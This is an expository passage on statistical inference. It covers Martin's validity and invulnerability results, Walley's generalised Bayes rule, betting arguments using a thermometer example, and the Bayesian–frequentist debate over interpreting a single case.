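A stricter test compares prices before and after the data. Suppose an engineer says that a cold store is within 0.1 degrees of freezing with probability at least 0.5. The engineer should then be willing to sell, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if the temperature is further than 0.1 from freezing. After any thermometer reading, the flat-prior posterior values the same ticket at 0.92 or more. An engineer who buys it back at that price loses at least 0.42, whatever the temperature. Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral—statistical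 reliability balance in scientific inference*, proves that a method that is valid relative to the engineer's stated prior knowledge never leads to this kind of loss. Where there is no prior knowledge, the result is trivial, because the selling price beforehand is 1 for every assertion and no method can buy a ticket back for more than that.

### Why ignorance stays ignorance under Bayes's rule

Peter Walley's theory of lower and upper probabilities has a stronger notion of coherence, which ties the prices after the data to those before it. Its natural rule for learning, the generalised Bayes rule, updates every prior in a set and keeps the lowest and highest results. If the set contains all priors, the result is again the vacuous belief function. In the thermometer example, with a reading of 1 and the assertion "θ is above 0", one prior puts all its weight on θ = 5 and another on θ = −5. The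 reading changes neither, so the lowest probability is 0 and the highest is 1. The same holds for every other nontrivial assertion.

In a passage Martin quotes, Walley calls the generalised Bayes rule one of many possible updating strategies and says that strategies using further assessments may be more precise. He did not conclude, then, that learning from ignorance is impossible. A valid contour is a strategy that uses further assessments. It keeps the model and replaces Walley's link between prior and posterior with a guarantee about error rates.

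### Invulnerability and long-run loss

Martin (2023) examines how much money a statistician could lose through this replacement. He adapts a betting setup from a 1957 paper by Fisher, in which one person bets on a die, a second bets on whether the first will profit, and a third bets against the second. Martin casts the statistician as the second person and a critic of the statistician's methods as the third. For any assertion and any price β, the critic may sell the statistician a ticket for β whenever the statistician's belief in the assertion exceeds β, so each purchase looks acceptable to the statistician. A method is invulnerable if these purchases never lose money on average, under any prior compatible with what is known beforehand.

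Martin proves that the generalised Bayes rule is invulnerable and that every invulnerable method is valid. A method with false confidence is not valid, so it is open to a long-run loss. In the thermometer example, suppose θ is 0 and a ticket priced at 0.90 pays 1 if θ differs from 0 by more than 0.1. The ticket pays nothing, so the buyer loses 0.90.

| Method | Share of readings in which it buys | Average loss per reading |
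|---|---|---|
| Flat-prior posterior | 100% | 0.90 |
| Likelihood-ranked contour | 8% | 0.07 |
| Vacuous belief function | 0% | 0 |

Validity limits the average loss to β(1 − β), which is 0.09 here and never more than 0.25, but does not eliminate it. With no prior information, an invulnerable method must practically never give any belief to a false assertion, because every ticket on a false assertion loses. For the thermometer, only the vacuous belief function meets this requirement, because any range of readings that is possible at one temperature is possible at every other.

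Martin leaves open whether any consonant method can be invulnerable. The vacuous method trivially is. The likelihood-ranked contour for the two draws is a more informative example. It gives belief only to assertions that contain every value of θ the draws allow, so it never gives belief to a false assertion. This is possible because some draws rule out some values of θ completely, which never happens with normal errors.

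Martin's critic needs only one value of θ at which the statistician loses, whereas Buehler's Paula needs a class of data in which she profits whatever θ is. If the temperature is really 3 degrees, a statistician using the flat-prior posterior buys the same ticket at 0.90 and gains 0.10 every time. A critic who does not know θ cannot tell which side of the bet to take, which is why Martin describes the critic as clever or lucky. The result shows how much a statistician with false confidence can lose at the worst value of θ, but it does not supply a scheme for taking money from Bayesians.

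For a problem with no prior information and normal errors, the methods compare as follows.

| Property | Flat-prior posterior | Valid contour | Vacuous belief function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sure loss after a given data set | yes | yes | yes |
| Valid for every assertion | no | yes | yes |
| Invulnerable | no | no | yes |
| Follows from updating all priors | no | no | yes |

A posterior from a single proper prior is invulnerable relative to that prior, so the second column does not describe a Bayesian whose prior represents genuine knowledge.

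### Three positions on the single case

Frequentists who follow Neyman can accept all these examples, since they never claimed that 7/9 applied to the draws 3 and 3. But hardly anyone uses intervals the way they prescribe. *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*, by Richard Morey and colleagues, uses examples like the one with two draws to argue that coverage by itself has no interesting implications for inference. When the paper was discussed on Andrew Gelman's blog in 2014, one commenter objected that judging a measurement already made was an off-label use of intervals. A reply compared this to calling intoxication "an off-label use of vodka". Since the objection rules out nearly every actual use of intervals, it gives little help to the people who use them.

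Martin and others who think that calibration gives belief its scale offer a way to keep the single-case interpretation. A statement about one θ can never be proved wrong, so in Martin's view, a statistician who only has to be coherent has little reason to be careful. Martin quotes Nancy Reid and Cox, who call it unacceptable for a way of representing uncertainty to "give systematically misleading conclusions" if used repeatedly. On this view, we trust a belief of 0.95 as we trust a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. The analogy is good, but as the examples above show, the error rate has to be that of the instrument in use. Someone who knows that the reading came from the normal thermometer should not quote the average error rate of both thermometers.

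Bayesians disagree about how much frequency properties matter. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) argues that coverage has no bearing on the epistemic status of a statement about one interval, and that confidence guides acceptance, not reasoning. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, a 2026 post, Gelman follows Donald Rubin in treating Bayesian statistics as a way to produce inferences and frequentist statistics as a way to evaluate them, and calls the latter "the only game in town" for comparing methods. However, Gelman wants to evaluate methods over reasonable parameter values and does not care about the worst case. The post criticises classical corrections for multiple comparisons because they protect against the case where all true effects are exactly zero, which Gelman considers generally irrelevant.

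Gelman's objection directly challenges validity, which requires protection at every parameter value. The objection is strongest where there is real background knowledge. In the 2014 post, Gelman imagines a study of a small effect with an estimated odds ratio of 3.0 and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.2. The interval may have perfect coverage, but real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2. A valid contour with no prior information treats both ends as equally plausible. Searching for relevant subsets would not expose this problem, because the missing information is not in the data. Partial priors can add some of that information, but their guarantee is weaker.

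The worst case matters more when nobody can say which values are reasonable, as with a satellite that might be on a collision course. It also matters more when strangers will use the method, as in Martin's software argument.

One commenter on the 2026 post gave an example meant to show that frequentists cannot deal with single cases at all. Someone pours a bottle of fuel into a generator, runs it until it stops, and tries to work out how much fuel was in the bottle from the temperatures and power output recorded during the run. The commenter concluded that Bayes can answer this using probability and frequentism cannot. Frequentism indeed cannot assign probabilities to the amount, since it was fixed and will not recur. But if the recording errors have a known distribution, a valid contour can still show which amounts are plausible. The calculation needs only errors that could have come out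 differently, not other bottles or generators.
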